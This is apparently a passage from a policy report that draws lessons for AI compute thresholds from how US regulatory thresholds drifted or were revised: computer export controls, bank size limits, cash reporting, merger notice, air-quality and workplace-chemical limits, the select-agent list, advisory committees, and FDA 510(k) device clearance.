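Auditors thought the department had raised one threshold too eagerly, but other numbers in the same rules hardly moved. In 2006 an anti-terrorism control still applied to computers above 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were at least a thousand times faster, at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" another figure, 500 MTOPS, in a provision on the review of certain licence applications.

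### Was it drift?

The executive departed from its mandate as written in the 1997 law, because it repeatedly changed the threshold without the full analysis the law required. The case that it departed from the law's purpose is weaker, because US export policy was meant to protect the computer industry as well as national security. If a computer really is impossible to control, requiring a licence for it hurts American sellers without improving national security.

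Clinton, a Democrat, and George W. Bush, a Republican, raised the threshold for much the same reasons, and the auditors objected to both, so elections don't explain the pattern. Bureaucratic drift describes it better, if the White House counts as part of the bureaucracy. The specialists most worried about nuclear weapons did not push for the increases.

Capture is more plausible here than in any of the AI cases so far. The industry asked for the 2002 increase and supplied a forecast that turned out to be wrong, and the government relied on that forecast without checking it. The old threshold was also doing little commercial harm. In 2001, Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. This evidence meets most of the standard Carpenter and Moss proposed, but it doesn't prove that the increase harmed the public. The audits identify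 a risk to national security but don't show that a country built a better weapon because of the increase.

### Banks: Congress moves the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to keep large banks from endangering the rest of the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The act also gave the Fed the power to raise that threshold for some of the standards, on the advice of a council of regulators, but not to lower it.

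In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion itself. Inflation since 2010 would have justified only about

$50 billion × 1.15 = $57.5 billion,

so nearly all of the increase was a decision to apply the stricter standards to fewer banks. This was an open mandate change. Congress let the Fed keep applying the standards to banks with at least $100 billion if it considered this appropriate for financial stability or for a bank's own safety. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and relaxed the rules for most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

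The failure of Silicon Valley Bank tested this arrangement. Its parent company grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits also exceeded the federal insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

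The Federal Reserve's review, published that April under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been slow to make it fix those they knew about. It said the Fed's response to the 2018 law and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the older liquidity rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023.

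Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the Fed relaxed its rules, denied that those changes were to blame. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, criticised the review's short timetable and reliance on unattributed interviews, and called for an independent inquiry. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Barr was a Democratic appointee who wanted stricter rules and Quarles was defending his own record.

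A lower threshold might not have saved the bank, as critics rightly say. Supervisors already had 31 open findings against it, so they knew it had problems. The Fed's 2022 stress test, which measures how banks would cope with a hypothetical crisis, assumed interest rates would fall, so a bank whose main problem was rising rates could have passed it. But the estimated liquidity shortfall suggests the older rules would have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets or reveal its problem sooner.

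The Fed still bears some responsibility, because the 2018 law left it discretion over banks as large as Silicon Valley Bank. It chose to relax the rules after new appointments, as coalitional drift would predict, but Congress had just asked for lighter regulation. I would call this a generous reading of a new mandate, which is harder to criticise as drift than the increases in the computer thresholds.

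Tightening the rules again was harder. In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but never adopted that version.

### Cash and mergers: a fixed number and an indexed one

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury decide how large a cash transaction had to be before a bank must report it. In 1972 the Treasury chose $10,000, which was then enough to buy several new cars. The figure was still $10,000 at the end of 2025. The US consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 313.7 in 2024, so an indexed threshold would have reached

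$10,000 × 313.7 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $75,000.

In 2024, $10,000 bought what about $1,330 had bought in 1972. Banks now file more than 20 million currency transaction reports a year, many on transactions that, adjusted for inflation, would have been too small to meet the 1972 threshold. This policy drift towards wider coverage gives police and prosecutors more data, while banks bear most of the cost.

The Treasury could have raised the threshold by regulation at any time. In 2020 Congress told it to review the threshold but didn't require a change. Bills introduced in 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In March 2025 the Treasury temporarily lowered the threshold to $200 for certain money-service businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, and in September it replaced this with a $1,000 threshold. The Treasury had left the general threshold unchanged for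 half a century, but it could evidently act quickly when it had a specific target.

The threshold for mergers was also fixed at first. A 1976 law required companies to notify the government before large mergers, generally those worth more than $15 million, and the figure didn't change for 24 years. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and added a formula to adjust it every year from 2005. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the formula and publishes the result, which was $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026.

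The formula follows gross national product, which grows with output as well as prices. If it had followed consumer prices from its base year of 2003, the threshold for 2025 would have been about

$50 million × 313.7 ÷ 184.0 ≈ $85 million.

A $100 million merger would then usually have required a notice, but under the actual formula it doesn't. The choice of index was a policy decision, because a price index would have kept the threshold constant in real terms, while the actual one keeps it constant relative to the size of the economy. Congress made that choice once, in public, and the FTC has had little room to depart from it since. If the formula sets the threshold too high, the FTC loses advance notice of some harmful mergers but can still challenge them.

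### Which design produced which movement

| Design | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The executive changes the number after reporting its reasons | Computer exports | Frequent increases, with market availability replacing military use as the test |
| The legislature sets the number and gives experts discretion below it | Large banks | One large mandate change, then lighter rules within the discretion |
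| An agency may change the number but doesn't have to | Cash reports | Policy drift towards wider coverage for half a century |
| A formula in the statute changes the number every year | Mergers since 2005 | Small, predictable increases and almost no room for bureaucratic drift |

Four cases can't establish a general rule, and the industries differ in more than the design of their thresholds. Computer makers had an obvious reason to campaign for each increase, while the cost of extra cash reports is spread over thousands of banks. Still, the EU's unchanged compute threshold looks more like the cash-reporting threshold than the computer one, because in both cases an agency had the power to update the threshold but left it unchanged as its coverage widened.

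A formula works well for mergers partly because money is easy to measure. Government statisticians publish price and output figures for many other purposes, and the FTC has no influence over the figures. Nobody publishes a comparable index of how dangerous a given amount of AI training compute has become. A regulator would have to build one from capability tests, and by choosing the tests it would regain much of the discretion that the formula was meant to remove.

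Inflation also pushes thresholds in a single direction, since a threshold meant to cover the same real transactions has to rise with prices. A compute threshold may have to fall if it is meant to track a dangerous capability, or rise if it is meant to track the leading developers. A legislature would have to choose between these aims before it could write a formula. Indexing the threshold to the largest training run would resemble the merger formula.

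The limit on hardware speed is a closer match to AI compute thresholds. MTOPS and FLOP both count operations as a stand-in for what someone could do with the computing power, and both miss ways of getting the same result while staying under the threshold. Buyers could get around the computer threshold by linking smaller machines. An AI developer can distil a large model into a smaller one, or let a small model work longer on each problem.

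The comparison between supercomputers and AI models is weaker on expertise. A 1998 Energy Department study found that a fast computer's value to a nuclear programme depended heavily on the quality of the programme's test data, so a country without data or experienced designers would gain little from buying one. An AI model may supply some of the missing expertise. Raising an AI threshold could therefore help people who would have had no use for a supercomputer.

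AI developers are likely to repeat the argument that succeeded in the computer case. If a model that anyone can download can already help with a dangerous task, developers of equally capable models will say that regulating theirs is pointless. That is a fair argument against an export licence, whose only purpose is to keep a product from certain buyers. It is much less convincing against a duty to test a model before release, because the developer can still find and fix dangers that the downloadable model doesn't share.

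## Case histories of scientific review: air, workplace chemicals and pathogens

Nobody had to consult a scientific committee before raising the computer, bank or merger thresholds. The Clean Air Act, however, requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on air pollution every five years, and a committee of outside scientists advises it each time. Limits on chemicals in workplace air have no such deadline. The government issued its first limits of both kinds in spring 1971. Those for particles and ozone have changed several times since then, while most of the workplace limits haven't changed.

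### Air quality and the five-year clock

The EPA administrator must set the main limit for each pollutant at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court has ruled that the administrator can't consider costs when setting it. In 1977 Congress required the administrator to finish a thorough review of every limit, and of the science behind it, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that this duty exists to keep the limits from falling too far behind the evidence.

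The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has seven members, who must include a physician and someone from a state air-pollution agency. It does its own review and sends the administrator its recommendations about a year before the deadline. The recommendations aren't binding, but an administrator whose rule differs from them in any important respect has to explain why.

The table gives the main limits for three pollutants. The ozone figures come from EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. Fine particles are those less than 2.5 micrometres across.

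| Pollutant | Successive decisions | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual average (micrograms per cubic metre) | 15 (1997), kept (2006), 12 (2012), kept (2020), 9 (2024) | 9 years |
| Ozone (parts per million) | 0.08 over one hour, for a wider group of oxidants (1971); 0.12 over one hour (1979); kept (1993); 0.08 over eight hours (1997); 0.075 (2008); 0.070 (2015); kept (2020) | 14 years |
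| Lead, three-month average (micrograms per cubic metre) | 1.5 (1978), 0.15 (2008), kept (2016) | 30 years |

The EPA has missed most of its deadlines. Nine deadlines had passed by the end of 2020, and by then the agency had made six decisions on ozone, including one in 1979, and completed two reviews of lead. Several of these came only after lawsuits. EPA's *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards* records that the American Lung Association sued in 1991, when the ozone limit was 12 years old. A Missouri environmental group sued over lead in 2004, and a judge set the deadline that led to the 2008 limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015), the EPA lowered the particle limit to 12 micrograms per cubic meter partly because of a court order and a consent agreement.

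The agency often ignored its review deadline, but the deadline still mattered because a missed date is easy to prove. The judge in the lead case had to decide only whether five years had passed, not how much lead was dangerous. A two-year review requirement in an AI law would need someone with a similar right to enforce it.

The EPA can also change parts of the standard that the table doesn't show. Before 2008 it rounded ozone readings to two decimal places, so a city at 0.084 met a limit of 0.08. Adding a third decimal place ended that allowance, so the 2008 change was bigger than it looks. Compliance also depends on the fourth-highest day of each year, averaged over three years, so the three worst days of each year don't count. Replacing "fourth" with "tenth" would weaken the standard without changing the 0.070 limit, just as new rules on what counts as training compute could weaken the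 EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### When administrators rejected the advice

Stephen Johnson, who ran the EPA under George W. Bush, rejected CASAC's advice twice. In 2006 nearly all the members of its particle panel recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14, and Johnson kept it at 15, saying the evidence was too uncertain to justify a lower one. CASAC wrote to him to object. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA because he hadn't adequately explained it.

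In the same 2006 rule, Johnson cut the separate 24-hour limit for fine particles from 65 to 35. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2006 National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Particulate Matter (PM)* (2013), the EPA later found 120 counties and parts of counties in 18 states out of compliance with the 2006 standards. The tighter 24-hour limit makes it harder to explain his decision on the annual limit as simple capture.

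In 2008 CASAC unanimously recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and Johnson chose 0.075. This time the court upheld his decision, in 2013, partly because CASAC hadn't made clear how much of its recommendation rested on scientific findings and how much on a judgement about what margin of safety is adequate. Congress had left that judgement to the administrator. An AI panel that recommended a threshold could face the same problem.

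President Barack Obama was the next to override the committee. Lisa Jackson, his first EPA administrator, agreed with the scientists and prepared to bring the ozone limit into CASAC's range ahead of schedule. In September 2011 Obama asked her to withdraw the rule, citing the burden on a weak economy and the review already due in 2013. McCubbins and colleagues described this kind of pressure from within a governing coalition.

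Neither of Johnson's departures from CASAC's advice was permanent. After six years the particle limit fell below the range he had rejected, and after seven the ozone limit reached the top of CASAC's range. The law required another review, so the committee could make its case again and the next administrator had to respond.

### Workplace limits without a clock

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets permissible exposure limits, which cap how much of a chemical workers may breathe. Congress gave the new agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure, so that workers would have some protection at once. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits, most from a list published in 1968 by a private association of industrial hygienists. The law required OSHA to protect workers' health as far as feasible but set no date for revisiting these limits.

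The association revised its list every year, but OSHA's copy stayed the same, so the legal limits fell further behind the private ones.

Even in 1968 the list wasn't purely scientific. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem reported in 1988 that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the association's limits for 104 substances. For 15 of them, the association's documentation cited only these communications. Any influence industry had on the limits would have carried over into OSHA's standards when OSHA adopted them.

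In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule tightened 212 existing limits and set 164 new ones, and OSHA estimated that it would prevent about 700 deaths a year. In *Why OSHA Can't Regulate*, the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stricter regulation, credits the effort to John Pendergrass, a Reagan appointee. The centre otherwise harshly criticises Reagan's appointees, accusing them of helping employers at the expense of the agency's duty to protect workers.

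Trade groups sued because they considered some of the limits too strict, and the AFL-CIO, a union federation, sued because it considered others too weak. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the whole rule. It applied the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, under which OSHA must first show that a substance poses a significant risk at current exposures. The judges held that OSHA had to show this for each substance separately, and to show that the affected industries could meet each new limit. OSHA had instead relied on general safety factors and estimates for whole sectors of the economy. In 1993 it went back to the 1971 limits.

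The court required a standard of proof that OSHA could meet for one chemical at a time but hardly for 428 at once. It didn't find that the new limits were wrong. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA took from 15 months to 19 years to issue individual safety or health standards between 1981 and 2010, averaging more than seven years. Experts and officials blamed extra procedures, changing priorities and the strictness of the courts. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that a quarter of OSHA's standards took ten years or more, and that the agency needed about 50 percent longer than the EPA.

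Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* relays a count of 47 safety standards in the 1980s and 1990s and 11 more by 2012, or 58 in about 30 years. If every one of those had concerned a chemical, which they didn't, redoing the 376 limits from the 1989 rule would have taken

376 ÷ (58 ÷ 30) ≈ 194 years.

OSHA looks like an exception to Yackee and Yackee's finding that procedural requirements do little to slow federal agencies. It began developing its silica standard in 1974 and issued it in 2016.

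This is almost pure policy drift. Toxicologists learned more but the limits didn't change, and OSHA itself now suggests that employers consider stricter limits than the ones it enforces. Agency staff and at least one political appointee wanted to update the enforced limits. The lack of a review deadline explains part of the difference from air quality, since no one could sue OSHA for leaving a limit unchanged for five years. The standard of proof probably explains more, because the EPA needs to justify only a judgement about public health. The EPA also has only a handful of common pollutants to review. A deadline would have forced OSHA to start more reviews, but it wouldn't have made the new limits easier to defend in court.

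AI evaluators face many possible misuses, and there is little evidence on most of them. If a court required separate proof of significant risk for every capability on a regulator's list, the list could become outdated, as OSHA's did, even with a regulator eager to revise it.

### The list of dangerous pathogens

The US government's list of "select agents" resembles a dangerous-capability threshold more closely than a pollution limit does. It names pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat. The experts who compile it judge what someone could do with them, whether or not anyone has tried. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must register, secure it and have their staff vetted. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists threats to people through its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Department of Agriculture lists threats to animals and plants.

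NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, summarises the criteria as an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, whether drugs against it exist and work, and "other criteria" such as ease of production and difficulty of decontamination. The law provides no formula for combining them. Smallpox is dangerous by nearly all of these criteria and is on the list. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, but it is not on the list because it rarely passes between people and a good vaccine exists. Some of the factors most specific to deliberate misuse, such as ease of production, fall under "other criteria", where the experts have the most discretion.

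HHS has added agents to its list when new threats appeared. In 2012 it added the virus that causes SARS, along with Lujo and Chapare, two viruses that scientists had first identified in the previous decade. In November 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, effective immediately and without a prior comment period.

Removals take longer. HHS proposed dropping three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, in January 2016 and shelved the idea a year later. It asked for comments again in 2020, and CDC (2024) published a new proposal in January 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) records the final decision that December to remove five agents, effective January 2025: the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a fungus-like organism that attacks maize. The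 January 2024 proposal also included moving Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group with the strictest security rules. CDC considered adding hantaviruses but decided against it.

The case for removing *Brucella* was reasonable. NCDHHS notes its low death rate and the broad public support for taking it off the list. The Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, APHIS (2024), said that removing regulatory barriers would help research on vaccines and diagnostics. The change helped laboratories, but it will also help farmers if the research succeeds, and nobody has shown that *Brucella* became more dangerous after 2016. The nine years it took to remove more likely reflect how officials see their own risks. An official who delists an agent that later turns up in an attack will have to answer for it, while nobody hears about a vaccine study that a needless listing prevented.

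Congress told both departments to review and republish the list every two years. Nearly eight years passed between the final rules of January 2017 and December 2024. The Agriculture Department's rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes its review as biennial because the department started it within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, an agency that takes five years over each review and waits two years before starting the next would meet the requirement while publishing a list only every seven years.

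The FRONTIER Act's two-year deadline applies to a published determination, which leaves less room for this way of counting. But the Act's power would work in only one direction, as if HHS could remove pathogens from its list but never add any.

### Replacing the air advisers

The Clean Air Act doesn't stop an EPA administrator from choosing advisers who already agree with him, and administrators of both parties have often done so since 2017.

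Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees in October 2017. He said that people who depended on the agency for money couldn't advise it independently. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that the EPA hadn't adequately explained the policy. By then Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, had appointed five new members to the seven-member CASAC. In October 2018 he also disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists that had been helping the committee with the particle review. He justified consulting fewer scientists by saying he wanted to finish the particle and ozone reviews by the end of 2020, even though Congress had created the review schedule to bring science into the decision.

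CASAC told Wheeler in April 2019 that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked him to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. He gave it a pool of consultants instead. The committee then split over the annual limit of 12. Some members thought the evidence linking fine particles to deaths was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to recent studies that found harm in areas below 12. Wheeler sided with the first group and kept the limit in December 2020.

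In March 2021 Joe Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee. He said he was restoring scientific integrity after political interference, and cited the grant ban and the loss of the specialist panels. All members of the committee he appointed agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. Regan chose 9 in 2024.

The EPA dismissed that committee too, in January 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, and said it was reversing the previous administration's politicisation. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) reports that the agency then rebuilt the committee and reappointed Tony Cox, its chair during Trump's first term, to lead it.

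### New evidence or new members?

Both the evidence on fine particles and the people reviewing it changed between 2019 and 2022, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Two narrower comparisons help distinguish them.

In October 2019 the specialists Wheeler had dismissed met on their own and reviewed the same EPA documents as the official committee. They recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10, which differed from the committee's advice, so membership must have mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the dismissed panel was larger, had more relevant expertise, and had reason to be annoyed with Wheeler. The difference in expertise, however, was itself a result of the change in membership.

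The other comparison follows one person across both reviews. The D.C. Circuit noted that two members served on CASAC both times. One of them supported keeping the limit at 12 in the earlier review, but after reading the newer studies he concluded that it didn't protect public health. One person is weak evidence, and he may also have responded to his new colleagues, or Regan may have kept him because he seemed open to persuasion. Still, his change of mind suggests that the new evidence was strong enough to convince someone who had been sceptical.

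| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Advice on the annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel and official committee, 2019 | Evidence | Members | 8 to 10, against no consensus on leaving 12 |
| Returning member, 2019 and 2022 | Person | Evidence | Keep 12, then lower it |

The administrators also read the studies differently. Each study reports the average pollution level where its subjects lived. Wheeler averaged these figures, got 13.5, and took some reassurance from the limit already being lower, at 12. Regan found the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it. The study that reported 9.3 was new, so the difference was partly due to new evidence. But even if both had used the same studies, with averages from 9.3 to 18, for example, Wheeler's method would justify a limit far above the one Regan's would require. Regan's method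 is more cautious, and the law leaves the degree of caution to the administrator's judgement.

In November 2025 Trump's EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the 2024 limit. The agency had earlier said it would write a new rule, but it now agreed with the industry groups and states that were suing it. They argued that Regan had acted a year ahead of the five-year schedule without the "thorough review" the law requires. The court unanimously refused in June 2026. It held that the law requires a thorough review at least every five years, but that an administrator who learns something sooner can revise a limit on a narrower record. Cancellation by the court would have spared the EPA a new rulemaking (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

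Twenty-five states have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that early revisions on a partial record give changing policy views too much weight relative to the science. This argument has some merit, because an administrator in a hurry could choose the studies as well as the committee. But without the power to act early, the agency might have to leave a limit in place for years after strong new evidence appeared.

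The limit has also been slow to take effect. An administration that can't repeal a threshold can still delay the steps needed to put it into effect. In this case, the EPA must first decide which areas meet the limit, and in July 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the agency to do so by February 2027.

CASAC's membership may have become so contested because of the committee's influence in court. Foley Hoag's lawyer has claimed that CASAC's agreement is both necessary and sufficient for an air rule to survive a legal challenge. That is an overstatement, since Johnson's ozone limit survived without CASAC's agreement. But if judges trust the committee, an administrator who controls its membership can get the rule he wants and a favourable record to defend it with. Having to explain departures from expert advice makes the advice harder to ignore, which gives administrators more reason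 to replace the experts.

This is coalitional drift as defined here. The relevant parts of the statute haven't changed since 1977 and still require limits that reflect the latest science. If Cox's committee now finds that 12 was safe after all, it will be useful to check whether it cites studies that its predecessor hadn't seen.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed his own. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). His department also said that without the dismissals, the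 Trump administration couldn't have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. Fixed terms exist to prevent a new administration from quickly appointing a majority, so the department was openly citing a protection against coalitional drift as a reason for the dismissals.

Within months, the new committee weakened the recommendation that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine and the broad recommendation of COVID-19 shots. Then, on January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children without consulting the committee, so Kennedy's appointment of new members can't explain that decision.

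New evidence doesn't explain it well either. Government lawyers told the court that Trump had ordered a review because the United States had been a "high outlier" among countries in the number of vaccines it recommended. Foreign practice is relevant, since other countries' experts had access to the same studies and often recommended fewer vaccines. But it isn't a new finding about the safety or benefit of any vaccine, and countries differ in how common a disease is and how reliably their health systems find infected mothers.

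The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, federal district judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and suspended the January changes. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist, 2026), from a newsletter that supports the plaintiffs, lists his three grounds. The CDC had bypassed a committee whose recommendations several federal laws rely on, the committee wasn't "fairly balanced" as the law on advisory committees requires, and the government hadn't given an adequate reason for abandoning its long-standing process. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

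That count may partly reflect a weak defence. Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, complains that the Justice Department never gave the court the members' CVs or other evidence of their qualifications. Siri is a lawyer who has long fought vaccine requirements, and he thinks the old committee cared too little about safety. Retsef Levi, one of the blocked members, questioned how a judge could assess who is fit to serve on a vaccine panel. But the law asks judges to decide whether a committee is balanced, and a requirement of expertise would mean little if no court could apply it.

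The government appealed only the part of the order that blocked the appointments, not the parts that restored the old childhood schedule and cancelled the committee's votes. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the chief judge of the Boston appeals court said at a hearing on October 6, 2026 that Murphy hadn't explained what authorised him to block the members or what harm this would prevent. If the appeals court agrees, judges will still be able to cancel a badly composed committee's advice, but they may find it harder to remove the people who gave it.

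Murphy's order protected the old recommendations but left nobody to make new ones. ACIP hasn't met since December 2025. The department began looking for new members in October, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026), a newsletter from a group that has tried to join the case on the other side. Most private insurers don't have to cover a new vaccine without charge until ACIP recommends it. *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a 63-year-old with asthma who paid $40 for a flu vaccine that regulators had approved in August. For insurance plans that follow the calendar year, a recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage mandatory from January 2028, while one in January 2027 might not do so until January 2029.

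An AI law that gave a committee a binding role could fail in the same way. California's SB 1047 would have required an expert board to approve any change to the compute threshold, so a governor who opposed a change could have blocked it by leaving enough seats empty. A court ruling that disqualified the governor's appointees would have had the same effect.

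## Case histories of delegated approval: medical devices and aircraft

Committees like CASAC and ACIP advise on general rules, but regulators of medical devices and aircraft must also approve individual products, and they lack the staff to examine each one from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most of the devices it reviews with devices already on the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Either shortcut can lower the standard a product has to meet without any change to the rules.

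### Approval by comparison

Until 1976, companies could generally sell medical devices in the United States without an FDA review. That year, Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. It intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Under section 510(k) of the law, a company with a moderate-risk device only has to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it and show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, which regulators call the predicate.

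The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) sets out the definition of substantial equivalence that Congress adopted in 1990. A new device must have the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and raises no different questions of safety. Clearance therefore means only that the new device is as good as the old one. The chains of predicates start with devices from before 1976, which the FDA never assessed individually.

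The 1990 law also let newer devices serve as predicates, so a chain of comparisons can lead a long way from its starting point. Suppose 2 percent of patients need the first device replaced, and each successor is 5 percent worse than its own predicate. The first successor has a replacement rate of 2.1 percent. A trial would need about 315,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so nobody will detect it. After 20 steps the rate is

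2% × 1.05^20 ≈ 5.3%.

A trial against the first device would now need only about 500 patients in each group, but the law doesn't require that comparison. The figures are invented, and many real successors are better than their predicates, but the process has no step for detecting those that aren't.

Approval chains also branch, and *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies one mesh from before 1976 with 183 descendants. Eleven meshes have more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public summaries contain no clinical data for any of them. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports that the FDA never clearly defined "intended use", so its reviewers have accepted heavily altered devices as equivalent to earlier ones.

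### The ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip

In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the predicates of the ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. They followed the predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, and found that the FDA had cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. RAPS (2013), a society of regulatory professionals, dates the clearance to 2005, perhaps because the FDA cleared different versions separately.

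The manufacturer, DePuy, had supported the hip's three main features with different predicates.

| Feature | Compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Porous surface that bone can grow into | Mostly hips that weren't metal-on-metal | Substantially different designs |
| Metal ball in a metal cup | A chain ending in three hips from before 1976 | Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before, because so many patients needed repeat surgery |
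| Very large ball, 57 to 63 mm across | Partly, implants for partial hip replacement | In those, the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage |

None of the predicates combined all three features. One metal-on-metal hip then in use had good clinical evidence supporting it, but its ball was at most 32 mm across and its cup contained a layer of plastic.

In September 2008 Australia's joint registry reported that DePuy's ASR XL hip needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. That year the registry for England and Wales put the hip's five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. A clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the higher rate was clear in the Australian data after nine months.

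Congress had never intended a hip like this to keep using the 510(k) route. It was a class III device, and the law let such devices use the route only until the FDA moved them to premarket approval or a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the agency to draw up a schedule for moving the remaining devices. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites GAO's count of 228 class III clearances between 2003 and 2007. The FDA finally required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

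The FDA departed from its mandate by leaving the hips on a temporary route for 40 years. The long chain of predicates was also a fault, but it was lawful.

### What the Institute of Medicine concluded

The Institute of Medicine, a private body that advised the government on health, had reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. In July 2011, its committee recommended that Congress replace the route. The FDA had described it as a way to provide safe and effective devices and promote innovation. The institute called these goals laudable but said they were not the ones Congress had written into the law. The committee's chairman, David Challoner, called them "fundamentally at odds with the statutes" (RAPS, 2011).

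Judged by the text of the law, the FDA had mostly stayed within its mandate, though it claimed to do more than the mandate allowed. A critic who accused the agency of drifting away from safety would have had to judge it by the law's broader purpose.

The committee reported that about 15 percent of the class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found 99.5 percent of those devices equivalent. That rate may overstate how easily devices passed review, because it excludes any submissions that companies withdrew when they expected an unfavorable decision. The committee also said that it saw no public-health crisis and that the data on devices already in use were too poor to support confident conclusions.

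Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the 510(k) process "should not be eliminated", according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The industry's trade group also rejected the IOM's report.

### Recalled predicates

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices that underwent the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a serious recall themselves (95 percent interval 3.6 to 11.4).

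*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 and includes less serious recalls. Companies or the FDA recalled 4,007 of them, or 11.4 percent. If a device cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, its chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher. That is a large increase, but only 0.8 percent of devices cited so many. Even if the bad predicates caused the whole increase, they would account for only about

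35,176 × 0.008 × 0.093 ≈ 26 recalls.

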